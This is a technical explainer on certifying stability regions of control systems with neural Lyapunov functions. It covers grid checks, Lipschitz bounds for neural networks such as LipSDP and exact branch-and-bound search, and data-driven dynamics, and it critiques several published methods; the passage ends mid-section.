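Making V steeper by multiplying it by a constant does not make the condition easier to satisfy. Multiplying V by k > 0 multiplies D by k, but it also multiplies L_V, and therefore L, by k. The condition becomes kD(y) < −kLτ, which is equivalent to the original. Only the ratio of the margin to L determines how fine the grid must be.

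Wei and colleagues design their networks with a preset cap on the Lipschitz constant of V, noting that a Lyapunov function on a bounded region can always be scaled down to meet such a cap. Richards and colleagues rely on rescaling to fix the level of the set they hope to certify at c = 1.

Squaring V does change the ratio. In the worked example, V² has the same level sets as V and proves the same region safe. It falls by 19% at each step, so its margin where V = 0.1 is 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019. Its steepest slope on the square is 2, so L = 2 × 1.9 = 3.8. The check now needs τ below about 0.0005, a tenth of the earlier value, and about 4 million grid points. The grid has to be finer because V² is flat near the origin and steep near the edge, and the steep part sets the L used for the whole square.

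Badings and colleagues take the logarithm of their certificate, which permits a much smaller Lipschitz constant. The original certificate must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, where ρ is the required probability of reaching the goal safely. For ρ = 99.9999%, the second number is a million. The certificate is never negative, so it can fall by at most 1 in a step from a starting state, but it must rise to at least a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Taking logarithms reduces the million to about 14. The decrease condition becomes somewhat harder to satisfy, but they find that the smaller threshold matters more in practice.

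### Continuous time

In continuous time, the quantity to check is V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x), which contains the slope of V instead of its value. A bound on the slope is no longer enough, because the check also needs to know how quickly the slope changes between one state and the next. In Euclidean distance,

|V̇(x) − V̇(y)| ≤ |∇V(x) − ∇V(y)| |f(x)| + |∇V(y)| |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (HS + L_V L_f) |x − y|,

where S is the greatest speed |f(x)| in the region and H bounds the second derivative of V.

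A ReLU network has no finite H, because its gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches. For example, near the diagonal x₁ = x₂ > 0, the gradient of V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) is (1, 0) where x₁ > x₂ and (0, 1) where x₁ < x₂, so V̇ is the first component of f on one side and the second on the other. If the system rotates, these components differ and V̇ jumps at the diagonal. A large margin at a grid point on one side then doesn't guarantee that V̇ is negative on the other.

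Wei and colleagues therefore require smooth activations for V. The second derivative is at most 0.77 in absolute value for tanh and 0.25 for softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU. They use such limits to derive a bound for the whole network. For two of the layer designs they consider, H is at most 0.77 times the number of hidden layers if the network has tanh activations and a Lipschitz bound of 1.

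Discrete time avoids the second derivative, but the check needs a finer grid when the time step is short. If the system in the worked example shrinks the state by 1% per step instead of 10%, the margin is a tenth as large, while L = 1 × (0.99 + 1) = 1.99 barely changes. The check then needs τ below 0.0005 and about 4 million points. After a short step, f(x) is close to x, so V(f(x)) and V(x) change almost together as x varies, but the formula L_V(L_f + 1) allows them to change in opposite directions. Proving that they change together requires bounding how much the slope of V differs between x and f(x), which again means bounding V's second derivative.

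### Why the check fails at the resting state

However fine the grid, the check fails in the cell that contains the origin. Let y be the grid point at the centre of that cell, so that |y| ≤ τ. The system does not leave the origin, so D(0) = 0. By the Lipschitz bound,

D(y) ≥ D(0) − L|y| ≥ −Lτ,

whereas the check requires D(y) < −Lτ. No choice of V, L or τ avoids this contradiction.

In practice, the check fails in a whole neighbourhood of the origin. In the worked example, a grid point passes only if 0.1V(y) > 1.9τ, so every grid point within 19τ of the origin fails. Certifying all states with V at least r requires τ < r/20. With a uniform grid, shrinking the uncertified square from r = 0.1 to r = 0.01 raises the number of points from 40,000 to 4 million.

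Using smaller cells only near the origin reduces the number of cells needed but doesn't remove the gap. If the cells shrink in proportion to their distance from the origin, halving r adds only about 1,200 cells, but covering every state except the origin would take infinitely many halvings. The problem is worse for a V that is quadratic near the origin, as |φ(x)|² typically is. Its margin falls with the square of the distance, so with a single L for the whole region, halving r requires cells a quarter as wide.

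Some methods leave the gap open. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball around the origin and prove that the system ends up near it and stays there. This suits their setting, since they allow disturbances that may never die out and can keep the system from settling exactly at the origin.

### Closing the gap with a quadratic function

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) aimed to close this gap in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*. The longer paper that followed, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, closes it with a second Lyapunov function near the origin.

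Near the origin, a smooth system is almost linear. In continuous time, write f(x) = Ax + e(x), where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin and the remainder e(x) shrinks faster than x does. Let V_P(x) = xᵀPx be the quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part, with P again found from PA + AᵀP = −Q for a chosen positive definite Q. Then

V̇_P(x) = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPe(x).

The first term is at most −λ|x|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. V_P therefore decreases wherever 2xᵀPe(x) < λ|x|². Checking this inequality directly is again difficult because both sides are zero at the origin. Liu and colleagues report that dReal may return a false counterexample near that point.

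Their solution is to remove the factor |x|² from both sides. By the mean value theorem, e(x) equals J·x, where J is the average of the remainder's matrix of partial derivatives, De, along the line from the origin to x. It is therefore enough to verify

2‖P De(x)‖ ≤ λ − ε

on a level set V_P ≤ c, for some small ε > 0. At the origin, De is zero, so the left side is zero while the right side is positive. The inequality now has a margin at the origin itself, and a finite check can prove it. The level set is an ellipsoid, so it contains the whole line from the origin to each of its states.

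For the earlier system ẋ = −x + x³, A is −1 and the remainder is x³, with derivative 3x². Choosing Q = 1 gives P = ½, and the condition becomes 3x² ≤ 1 − ε. It holds up to just under |x| = 0.577, although the true region extends to 1. The smaller region is enough because the quadratic function needs to cover only the states that the other check leaves out.

The same inequality explains why the pendulum without a torque limit was so easy to verify. Its only nonlinear term is the sine, so the remainder is sin θ − θ, whose derivative, cos θ − 1, always lies between −2 and 0. With the controller Liu and colleagues use, 2‖P De(x)‖ is at most about 0.98 at any angle, just under their threshold of 0.9999.

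Two further conditions join the quadratic function to the neural V:

- V̇(x) ≤ −ε wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, and
- every state with V(x) ≤ c₁ also satisfies V_P(x) ≤ c.

A system that starts with V at most c₂ reaches V = c₁ in finite time. It is then inside the ellipsoid, where it is proved to converge to the origin using V_P. If the level set V ≤ c₂ doesn't touch the edge of the checked region, all of it is a region of attraction.

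In discrete time, P solves AᵀPA − P = −Q instead. For the worked example, the function x₁² + x₂² falls by 19% at every step. The uncertified square V ≤ 0.1 lies inside the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.02, so any state that the grid check shows will enter the square then converges to the origin.

The repair requires f to be continuously differentiable and the system to approach the origin exponentially fast. The system ẋ = −x³ converges to the origin, but its linear part is zero, so no P exists. A ReLU controller can make f non-differentiable at the origin if one of its neurons switches there.

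### The pendulum experiment of Richards and colleagues

Richards and colleagues tested the grid check on their torque-limited pendulum, using a φ with three layers of 64 tanh neurons. They report neither the grid spacing nor the value of L, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation the proof required.

The *inverted pendulum* notebook on notebook.community, which covers a similar pendulum in continuous time, uses a grid from −0.5 to 0.5 on each axis, in normalised units, with a step of 0.002. That makes about 250,000 points for a system with two state variables. According to the accompanying text, the grid must be very fine because the theoretical Lipschitz constant of V̇ is conservative, but "in practice, one may be tempted to pick larger values."

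Richards and colleagues alternated between certifying a region and enlarging it:

1. Certify the largest level set V ≤ c that passes the check.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger level set and simulate the pendulum from each of them.
3. Label a state safe if its simulated path ends inside the certified set.
4. Retrain V so that its level set includes the safe states and V decreases at them, then repeat.

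The simulation only guides the training. Whatever labels it produces, the certified region still depends on the grid check.

The certified level set shrank after some updates because V no longer decreased in places where it had before, usually near the origin. To counter this, Richards and colleagues gave violations of the decrease condition a weight of 1,000 in the loss and divided each violation by V(x), which gives more weight to those near the origin. After 18 updates, the certified set covered most of the true region of attraction, which they had estimated by simulating the pendulum from every point of a grid.

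The network outperformed the quadratic function that comes with the LQR controller and a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial, which certified only a small region. However, Richards and colleagues computed both of these functions for a pendulum without a torque limit, and trained only the network on the torque-limited system used to compare all three. The result therefore shows the value of fitting V to the actual closed-loop system, but it is weaker evidence that a network can represent better Lyapunov functions than a polynomial can.

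## How tight are Lipschitz bounds for neural networks?

The grid check needs an upper bound L on the slope of D, and the formula L = L_V(L_f + 1) usually involves two networks, V and the controller inside f. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so most verifiers use an upper bound. These bounds range from nearly exact to many orders of magnitude too large. In two dimensions, doubling L roughly quadruples the number of grid points.

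A network from Badings and colleagues is small enough to compare the methods by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

Its weight matrices are A₁ = (4 −1; −1 1), where the semicolon separates the rows, and A₂ = (1 2). We measure distance in the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences.

### Multiplying the layers

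In the 1-norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest column sum of absolute values. These sums are 5 and 2 for A₁, and 1 and 2 for A₂. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 5 × 2 = 10.

This layer product takes almost no time to compute, even for a large network, and is still used. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) computes it using Euclidean distance and adjusts the weights at every training step to keep it below a chosen limit.

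The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often a very loose bound. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite published cases where it is 100 times too large and more than 10²⁰ times too large. They also give a two-neuron example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)). The layer product is a million, but the inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer one always outputs zero and the true constant is 0. The product is tight only if every layer stretches by its maximum at the same state and in the same direction, which may never happen.

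Choosing better weights can't always make the layer product a tight bound. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) cites a result that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a layer product below 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Splittgerber also trained 20 ReLU networks on |x| without limiting their weights. Their layer products averaged 3.12, while their exact Lipschitz constants averaged 1.15.

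### Weighted norms

In the small network, the output layer doubles only the second neuron, but the bound of 10 is computed as if it doubled both. Badings and colleagues correct this by weighting distances in the hidden layer so that a change in the first neuron counts half. The norm of A₂ is still 2, since a change of 1 in the first neuron counts as ½ and changes the output by 1, a ratio of 2. The first column of A₁ sums to ½ · 4 + 1 = 3 and the second to ½ · 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the norm of A₁ falls from 5 to 3. The bound becomes 3 × 2 = 6.

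Their algorithm finds the best weights in one pass from the output back to the input. It gives each neuron a weight in proportion to its greatest possible effect on the output. The result is the same as removing all the minus signs and multiplying the matrices:

(1 2) · (4 1; 1 1) = (6 3),

whose largest entry is 6. Weighted norms therefore account for the sizes of the weights along each path through the network, but not for paths that cancel.

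For ReLU networks, weighting a neuron is equivalent to rescaling it. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the layer product. Kuang and colleagues show that every ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product. They also searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer network, 100 neurons wide, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The search took 31 seconds and reduced the Euclidean layer product from 26.78 to 21.94.

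### Averaged activation operators

Combettes and Pesquet published a method in 2020 that accounts for some of the cancellation. It splits ReLU into two equal parts:

ReLU(v) = ½v + ½|v|.

The first part passes v on unchanged, so the two weight matrices multiply with their signs intact. This gives A₂A₁ = (2 1), whose norm is 2. The second part can reverse signs, so its bound is still the layer product, 10. Their average is ½(2 + 10) = 6. Badings and colleagues combine this with their weighted norms, which replaces the 10 with 6 and gives ½(2 + 6) = 4.

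In a deeper network, each hidden layer splits in the same way, so a network with n weight matrices needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. The networks Badings and colleagues use have four matrices and need 8 terms, but a network with twenty matrices needs more than 500,000. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compared 13 methods on random networks. With 40 neurons per layer and a ten-minute limit, Combettes and Pesquet's method failed at 20 layers.

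### Checking the bound of 4

The small network has only four on/off patterns, and all four occur:

| Neurons that are on | Example state | Gradient of h | Largest absolute entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| first only | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | 4 |
| second only | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| neither | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the 1-norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. The exact constant is therefore 4, and the combined bound cannot be improved.

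For most networks the combined bound is not exact, partly because it doesn't use the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) has Lipschitz constant 0 when b = 0, because the two terms cancel, and 1 when b = 1, because it rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1. A method that doesn't use b must return at least 1 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues prove that this gap can grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer.

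### Semidefinite programming

For Euclidean distance, LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) gives a much tighter bound. When the network's input changes, let v be the change in a neuron's input and w the change in its output. The slope of ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so w lies between 0 and v, which means w(v − w) ≥ 0.

In the small network, let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in the two inputs. Then v₁ = 4d₁ − d₂ and v₂ = −d₁ + d₂, and the output changes by w₁ + 2w₂. To prove a bound L, LipSDP looks for nonnegative multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ such that

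L²(d₁² + d₂²) − (w₁ + 2w₂)² ≥ 2λ₁w₁(v₁ − w₁) + 2λ₂w₂(v₂ − w₂)

for all values of d₁, d₂, w₁ and w₂. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so the output changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

The values λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 6.8 and L² = 17 satisfy this, because the left side minus the right side is then a sum of squares:

17(d₁ − 4w₁/17 + 0.4w₂)² + 17(d₂ + w₁/17 − 0.4w₂)² + 4.16w₂².

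The bound L = √17 ≈ 4.12 is exact because the gradient (4, −1) in the table has that length. The product of the layers' Euclidean norms gives a looser bound of 9.62.

For larger networks, LipSDP writes the inequality as a condition on one large matrix, and a solver searches for the multipliers that give the smallest L. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but reports severe problems with deep, wide networks. ECLipsE, a faster related method, replaces the large matrix with a sequence of small problems, one per layer. On the digit network of Kuang and colleagues, it gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling alone gave more than half of that improvement over the layer product in about a tenth of the time.

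One variant of LipSDP uses multipliers for pairs of neurons as well as for each neuron. This variant is not sound, and researchers have found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by using only one multiplier per neuron. In one of Splittgerber's tests, a network trained to predict wine quality had an exact Lipschitz constant of 1.74. The variant with pairs returned 1.30, which is too low to be a valid bound, and the version with one multiplier per neuron returned 1.84.

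Numerical errors can also invalidate a bound that is sound in theory, since semidefinite solvers sometimes return multipliers that violate the constraints. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore recheck the constraint after solving each layer's problem. If the multipliers violate it, they use a looser solution from a formula that needs no solver.

### Exact constants of small networks

A search can often find the exact constant without listing every on/off pattern. The mixed-integer method of Jordan and Dimakis does this in the 1-norm and the maximum norm. Splittgerber's ExLipBaB uses branch and bound instead. It handles Euclidean distance too, and any piecewise-linear activation. It works as follows:

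1. Find the neurons that can switch within the region. All the others have a fixed slope.
2. Let the slope of each undecided neuron be anything from 0 to 1, and compute the resulting range of every entry of the gradient. These ranges give an upper bound on the constant.
3. Take the region with the largest upper bound and split it where one of its undecided neurons switches.
4. Repeat until the region with the largest bound has no undecided neurons. The network is linear there, so the bound is exact.

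In the small network, the search finds the right answer at the second step. The first entry of the gradient lies between −2 and 4 and the second between −1 and 2, so the bound is 4. The search can take a long time for larger networks, but a user can stop it early because every intermediate bound is valid.

Splittgerber compared the methods on ReLU networks trained on three public data sets, using Euclidean distance over the whole input space:

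| Data set | Neurons per hidden layer | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 16, 16 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine quality | 12, 12 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bike sharing | 20, 16, 8 | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 | 11 hours |

The search took longer on the wine network than on the abalone network, even though the wine network has fewer neurons. Splittgerber attributes this to the wine network being divided into more linear pieces. With two hidden layers of 24 neurons, the search on the wine data had not finished after 12 hours.

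### Which bound is tightest at which size?

For ReLU networks with a few dozen neurons, an exact search is feasible and gives the tightest possible bound. LipSDP's bound is close to the exact value in the first two rows of the table, so even there the search tightens the bound only slightly.

Xu and Sivaranjani provide the most extensive comparison for larger networks, using Euclidean distance. For networks with up to 25 layers of up to 60 neurons, the tightest bounds came from LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron, a variant called GLipSDP, and the most accurate version of their own method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local. For networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, their method gave the tightest bounds. LipSDP had to split these networks into blocks of ten layers and multiply the blocks' bounds, and GLipSDP failed on layers wider than 60 neurons.

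But the networks in this comparison had random weights, and ECLipsE-Gen-Local bounds the slope only within a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP bounds it over the whole input space. In one case the local bound was more than ten million times smaller. Xu and Sivaranjani attribute such gaps to networks that are nearly flat inside the ball, so the figure is not evidence that ECLipsE-Gen-Local is better at bounding global constants.

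Neural Lyapunov functions are usually much shallower than the deep networks that LipSDP handles poorly, so this weakness matters less for them. Richards and colleagues, for example, use a three-layer tanh network. Exact search methods for piecewise-linear networks do not apply to it, because tanh is not piecewise linear.

The tightest bound may still take too long to compute during training, because each update to the network changes its Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues retrain and verify 3 to 10 times in a typical run, and each verification takes about 20 seconds. On networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, their combination of weights and averaging takes 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, the search that ExLipBaB extends, returned its first bound after 0.5 seconds. That bound was on average 40% larger than theirs, and LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

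This improvement takes little extra computation, yet it cut the average time to find and verify a certificate from 721 seconds to 108 for a pendulum required to reach its goal safely with 80% probability. At 90%, the version with the layer product did not reliably finish within 30 minutes, while the version with the better bound took 191 seconds.

### How much do loose bounds cost in the running example?

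The running example used f(x) = 0.9x and V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|), and its grid of about 200 points per axis relied on the exact Lipschitz constant L_V = 1. For a trained network, a verifier would not know its exact Lipschitz constant and would have to compute a bound from the weights.

In the maximum norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest row sum, again ignoring signs. The first layer of V computes ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), so its norm is 1. A neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(|x₁| − |x₂|) from all four of these, so that layer's norm is 4. The output layer adds two neurons, so its norm is 2. The product of the layer norms is 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, but the true Lipschitz constant of V is 1.

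Averaging reduces this to 2.5. Two of its four terms vanish because x₁ and −x₁ cancel when the first two matrices multiply with their signs intact, and likewise x₂ and −x₂. The other two terms are 2 and 8, and a quarter of their sum is 2.5. Adding weights reduces the 8 to 6 and the bound to 2. The check requires 0.1(0.1 − τ) > Lτ, so the number of points per axis is about 100(L + 0.1):

| Bound used | L_V | L | Points per axis | Total points |
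|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer product | 8 | 15.2 | 1,530 | 2.3 million |
| averaging | 2.5 | 4.75 | 485 | 235,000 |
| averaging and weights | 2 | 3.8 | 390 | 152,000 |
| exact constant of V | 1 | 1.9 | 200 | 40,000 |
| exact constant of D | – | 0.1 | 20 | 400 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 100 in total points. A tighter bound on V cannot eliminate this difference, because it comes from the formula L_V(L_f + 1). The formula adds the slopes of V(f(x)) and V(x), which are 0.9 and 1, but in this example the slopes subtract, leaving 0.1.

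Bounding D directly as a single network may not solve this, as a function considered by Kuang and colleagues shows. The function is σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is an activation function and μ > λ > 0. If σ is ReLU, μ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the two neurons always switch together, so the true constant is 0.1. LipSDP allows each neuron any slope from 0 to 1 independently of the other, so it cannot prove a bound below 1. With |x| in place of ReLU(x), each term needs two neurons with inputs of opposite sign, and LipSDP cannot prove a bound below 1.9, which is the same bound the formula gives.

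An exact search over D would find 0.1, provided the dynamics are also piecewise linear. For smooth networks, Wei and colleagues use bounds on second and third derivatives, because they find that bounds based only on values or slopes are typically too conservative for Lyapunov conditions.

### Local constants

A single global L also means that every cell must be sized as if the function were as steep there as in the steepest part of the region. This adds no grid points for V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is equally steep everywhere, but it accounts for most of the extra points that V² needs. If each cell uses the steepest slope within that cell, V² needs about 48,000 grid points instead of 4 million, close to the 40,000 that V needs.

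Local constants can also account for the cancellation between V(f(x)) and V(x). In a cell where no neuron of V switches at either x or f(x), the gradient of D is a single known vector. In the running example, this holds in every cell that does not cross a diagonal of the square. Where |x₁| is larger than |x₂|, for instance, V is |x₁| both before and after the step, so D is −0.1|x₁| and its constant is 0.1. The verifier has to fall back on 1.9 only in cells that cross a diagonal.

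Suppose the verifier starts with 20 cells per axis, leaves out the central square V ≤ 0.1, and splits each cell that fails into four. Every cell away from the diagonals passes on the first check. Those on the diagonals need up to four rounds of splitting, and the check finishes with about 700 cells instead of 40,000.

To find a local Lipschitz constant for a trained network, a verifier first bounds each neuron's input over the cell. Any ReLU whose input cannot change sign there has a fixed slope. ECLipsE-Gen-Local computes the semidefinite bound layer by layer from these narrower slope ranges. Unlike the global version, it uses the biases, because they affect each neuron's input range.

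The bound can be much tighter when the region is small. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, whose layer product was 3 × 10¹⁰ and whose slope at the centre of the test region was 0.0015. As they shrank the region, the bound fell by many orders of magnitude and eventually approached that slope. The most accurate version of the bound dropped most sharply at a radius of 1/25.

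Trained networks show smaller gains. Splittgerber computed exact local constants for a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons, trained on the wine data with an activation called MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs:

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 seconds |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 seconds |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 seconds |
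| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 seconds |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 seconds |

Restricting each input to a tenth of the range from −1 to 1 reduced the constant by only about a fifth but made the search about 70 times faster.

Local constants take longer to compute because each cell needs its own, while a single global constant covers the whole grid. At 5 seconds per cell, 40,000 cells would take more than two days on one processor. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions, where the local constant is close to the global one, and local methods for small regions. They also offer a version of their method that uses only formulas and runs almost instantly but gives a looser bound.

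## Can the check be made when the dynamics are known only from data?

Yes, the check can be made if a Lipschitz bound L_f on the dynamics is known from another source. Besides this bound, the grid check needs only the value f(y) at each grid point y. An engineer can find f(y) without a formula by putting the machine or a simulator into state y and recording its state one step later. The grid method's main advantage is that it doesn't need the equations themselves, as a solver such as dReal does. This matters because the available model of a real system is often a mixture of equations, simulation code and recorded data, as Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) point out in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*.

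### Adding the model error to the margin

Many methods first fit a model f̂ to the data and then check the model. Suppose the model's prediction is never further than e from the true next state. Then V(f(x)) exceeds V(f̂(x)) by at most L_V e. If D̂ is the change in V that the model predicts, and L̂ is a Lipschitz bound on D̂, then for every state x in the cell around y

D(x) ≤ D̂(x) + L_V e ≤ D̂(y) + L̂τ + L_V e.

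V therefore decreases throughout the cell if D̂(y) < −L̂τ − L_V e. The extra term L_V e is the same in continuous time, because an error of e in the state's rate of change alters V̇ by at most |∇V|e.

A finer grid reduces L̂τ but not L_V e. Suppose f̂(x) = 0.9x from the running example is only a model of the true system. Certifying every state with V at least 0.1 then requires τ < (0.01 − e)/2. With no error, the grid needs 200 points per axis. With e = 0.005 it needs 400, with e = 0.009 it needs 2,000, and with e = 0.01 no grid is fine enough. Since V falls by 0.1V per step, the check cannot certify any state where V is below 10e.

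Wei and colleagues reduce the extra term by letting it vary with the state. They assume a known bound ε(x) on the disturbance or model error at each state, and add |∇V(x)G| ε(x) to V̇, where the matrix G specifies how the disturbance enters the state equations. The term is therefore small where V is flat, and zero where the disturbance can only push the state in directions that leave V unchanged.

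### Learning inside the certified region

The model in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* also has an error bound that varies with the state. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to noisy measurements. At each state it gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and larger far from them. For a suitable constant β, the true next state lies within βσ(x) of the prediction at all states at once, with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%. A grid point passes if

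V(μ(y)) − V(y) < −Lτ − L_V βσ(y).

The Gaussian process makes a prediction at every grid point, so the grid can be much finer than the set of measurements. Learning then proceeds in rounds:

1. Find the largest level set in which every grid point passes.
2. Among the states and control inputs that keep the system inside this level set, try one where the model is very uncertain.
3. Add the measurement to the data, adjust the controller and repeat.

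Each measurement reduces σ nearby, so grid points just outside the level set begin to pass the check and the certified region grows. The system can collect data without leaving this region.

The 2017 paper demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction, and the initial controller had only a small region of attraction. Learning enlarged the certified region, which stayed inside the true region of attraction.

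The stated probability depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. β is calculated from an assumed limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and L from an assumed L_f. If β or L is too small, the true probability may be lower than the stated one.

### Transferring a proof from a learned model

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022) use one neural network as the model f̂ and another as V. They train V together with a controller and use dReal to check that V̇ is below −b for the learned model, where b is a required margin. The proof also holds for the true system if the model error can raise V̇ only by less than b.

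To bound the error at a state x, they compare it with the nearest sample y:

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − f̂(y)| + |f̂(y) − f̂(x)|.

If r is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample, the first term is at most L_f r. The second is at most a, the model's largest error at any sample. The third is at most r times a Lipschitz bound on the model, which LipSDP computes from the model's weights. The proof for the model also holds for the true system if L_V times the sum of these three bounds is below b.

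For the Van der Pol oscillator, L_f is 3.46, the model's Lipschitz bound is 5.20, r is 0.0005 and a is 0.0085. The model error is therefore at most 0.0128. Multiplying by L_V = 1.249 gives 0.016, which is below the required margin of 0.02. About two thirds of the error bound comes from a, the model's error at the samples, which more data would not necessarily reduce.

This took 9 million samples for a system with two state variables. According to Hsieh and colleagues, the samples formed an even grid of 3,000 by 3,000 points. The corners of the grid's cells are 0.0007 from the nearest sample, which raises the 0.016 to 0.018, still below 0.02. The same number of random samples would leave some gaps with a radius of about 0.002, which would bring the total to about 0.03, too large for the proof.

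In a second example, a wheeled robot follows a path, and the total is 0.099, just under the margin of 0.1. Here r is 0.0001, and covering only the two state variables at that distance takes about 64 million points.

The result is a proof with no failure probability, but it assumes that L_f is known and that the measurements have no noise. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the linear approximation at the origin is known, and they use it to build a quadratic Lyapunov function for the small ball that dReal leaves out.

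### Samples cannot prove a Lipschitz bound

All these methods need L_f, which measurements alone cannot provide, because sampled slopes give only a lower bound on it, as they do for a network. A similar problem arises for systems that switch between several linear rules. In *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2024), Debauche, Edwards and colleagues estimate the growth rate of such a system from the largest value of V(Ax)/V(x) at sampled states, and note that this does not give a formal upper bound.

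A common remedy is a method Wood and Zhang published in 1996. It records the steepest slope in each of many batches of samples and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these values. This distribution has a finite upper end, which is used as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The estimate can exceed every slope in the data, but it can still be too low.

A proven bound on the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, L_f, has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a physical law with known limits on its parameters. Zhou and colleagues' method is for unknown systems, but even they obtained L_f for the wheeled robot by bounding the partial derivatives of its true equations.

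### Railway power supplies

In *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) apply the grid check to the substations that power an electric railway. Several substations feed the same overhead line, and their voltage angles must return to normal after a short circuit. The state consists of one angle per substation.

Training and checking took 22 seconds for three substations, 295 seconds for four and 2,361 seconds for five. A neural Lyapunov method that used an exact-style solver instead of the grid took 72 seconds for three substations and 3,664 seconds for four, and failed on five after more than 13 hours. Liu, Zheng and Lu do not report how many grid points they used.

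They describe the result as a certificate that V decreases everywhere in the region, with no failure probability. However, their threshold may be too low for three reasons:

- They compute L_f from the slope of the dynamics at the resting state. The dynamics contain sines and cosines of the angle differences, so they may be steeper elsewhere.
- They take L_V to be the steepest slope of V at any grid point, but V may be steeper between grid points.
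- They use L_V(L_f + 1), which is the formula for discrete time, although their system is in continuous time. For ẋ = −x and V(x) = x⁴ between −1 and 1, this formula gives 8, but V̇ = −4x⁴ has a slope of up to 16.

Their criterion also requires every grid point to pass. But the grid point nearest the resting state always fails when the Lipschitz bound is valid, so if every point passes, the bound must be too small.

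The speed comparison is therefore between an estimate and a proof. The paper also reports six short-circuit tests on a hardware emulator, two for each system, and the substations recovered in all six. These results support the estimated regions, but each test follows only one path. The paper could have used a proven L_f, because the equations are known and no sine or cosine exceeds 1 in absolute value. A full proof would also need bounds on the first and second derivatives of V, and perhaps a finer grid.

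### Incremental stability of unknown systems

In *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) study incremental input-to-state stability. This property requires two trajectories with the same input to converge, and two with different inputs to end up within a distance that depends on how much the inputs differ. V is therefore a function of two states, and it must fall as the states approach each other.

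The method makes the grid check part of training by penalising the network until the margin m at the samples is at least Lr, where r is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample. Training also enforces a semidefinite constraint similar to LipSDP's, which proves the Lipschitz bound on V. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, L_f, is only estimated, using Wood and Zhang's method. The theorem's guarantee holds with certainty if the constants are correct.

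The paper prints the equations of its two test systems, so a reader can compare the estimates with the true slopes. One system is an electric motor with two state variables, current and speed. At each step the equations multiply both by 0.9, apart from cross-terms of 0.001 and a constant input. L_f is therefore 0.9, but the estimate is 0.048. With the estimate, L is 1.50 and the required margin is 0.006, so the reported margin of 0.01 is large enough. With the true slope, L is about 2.7 and the required margin is just under 0.011, so the check fails. The motor does have the property, because the difference between two trajectories shrinks by a tenth at each step, but this calculation does not prove it.

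The other system has one state variable between 0 and 0.5 and follows the rule

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.01(u(k) − √x(k)).

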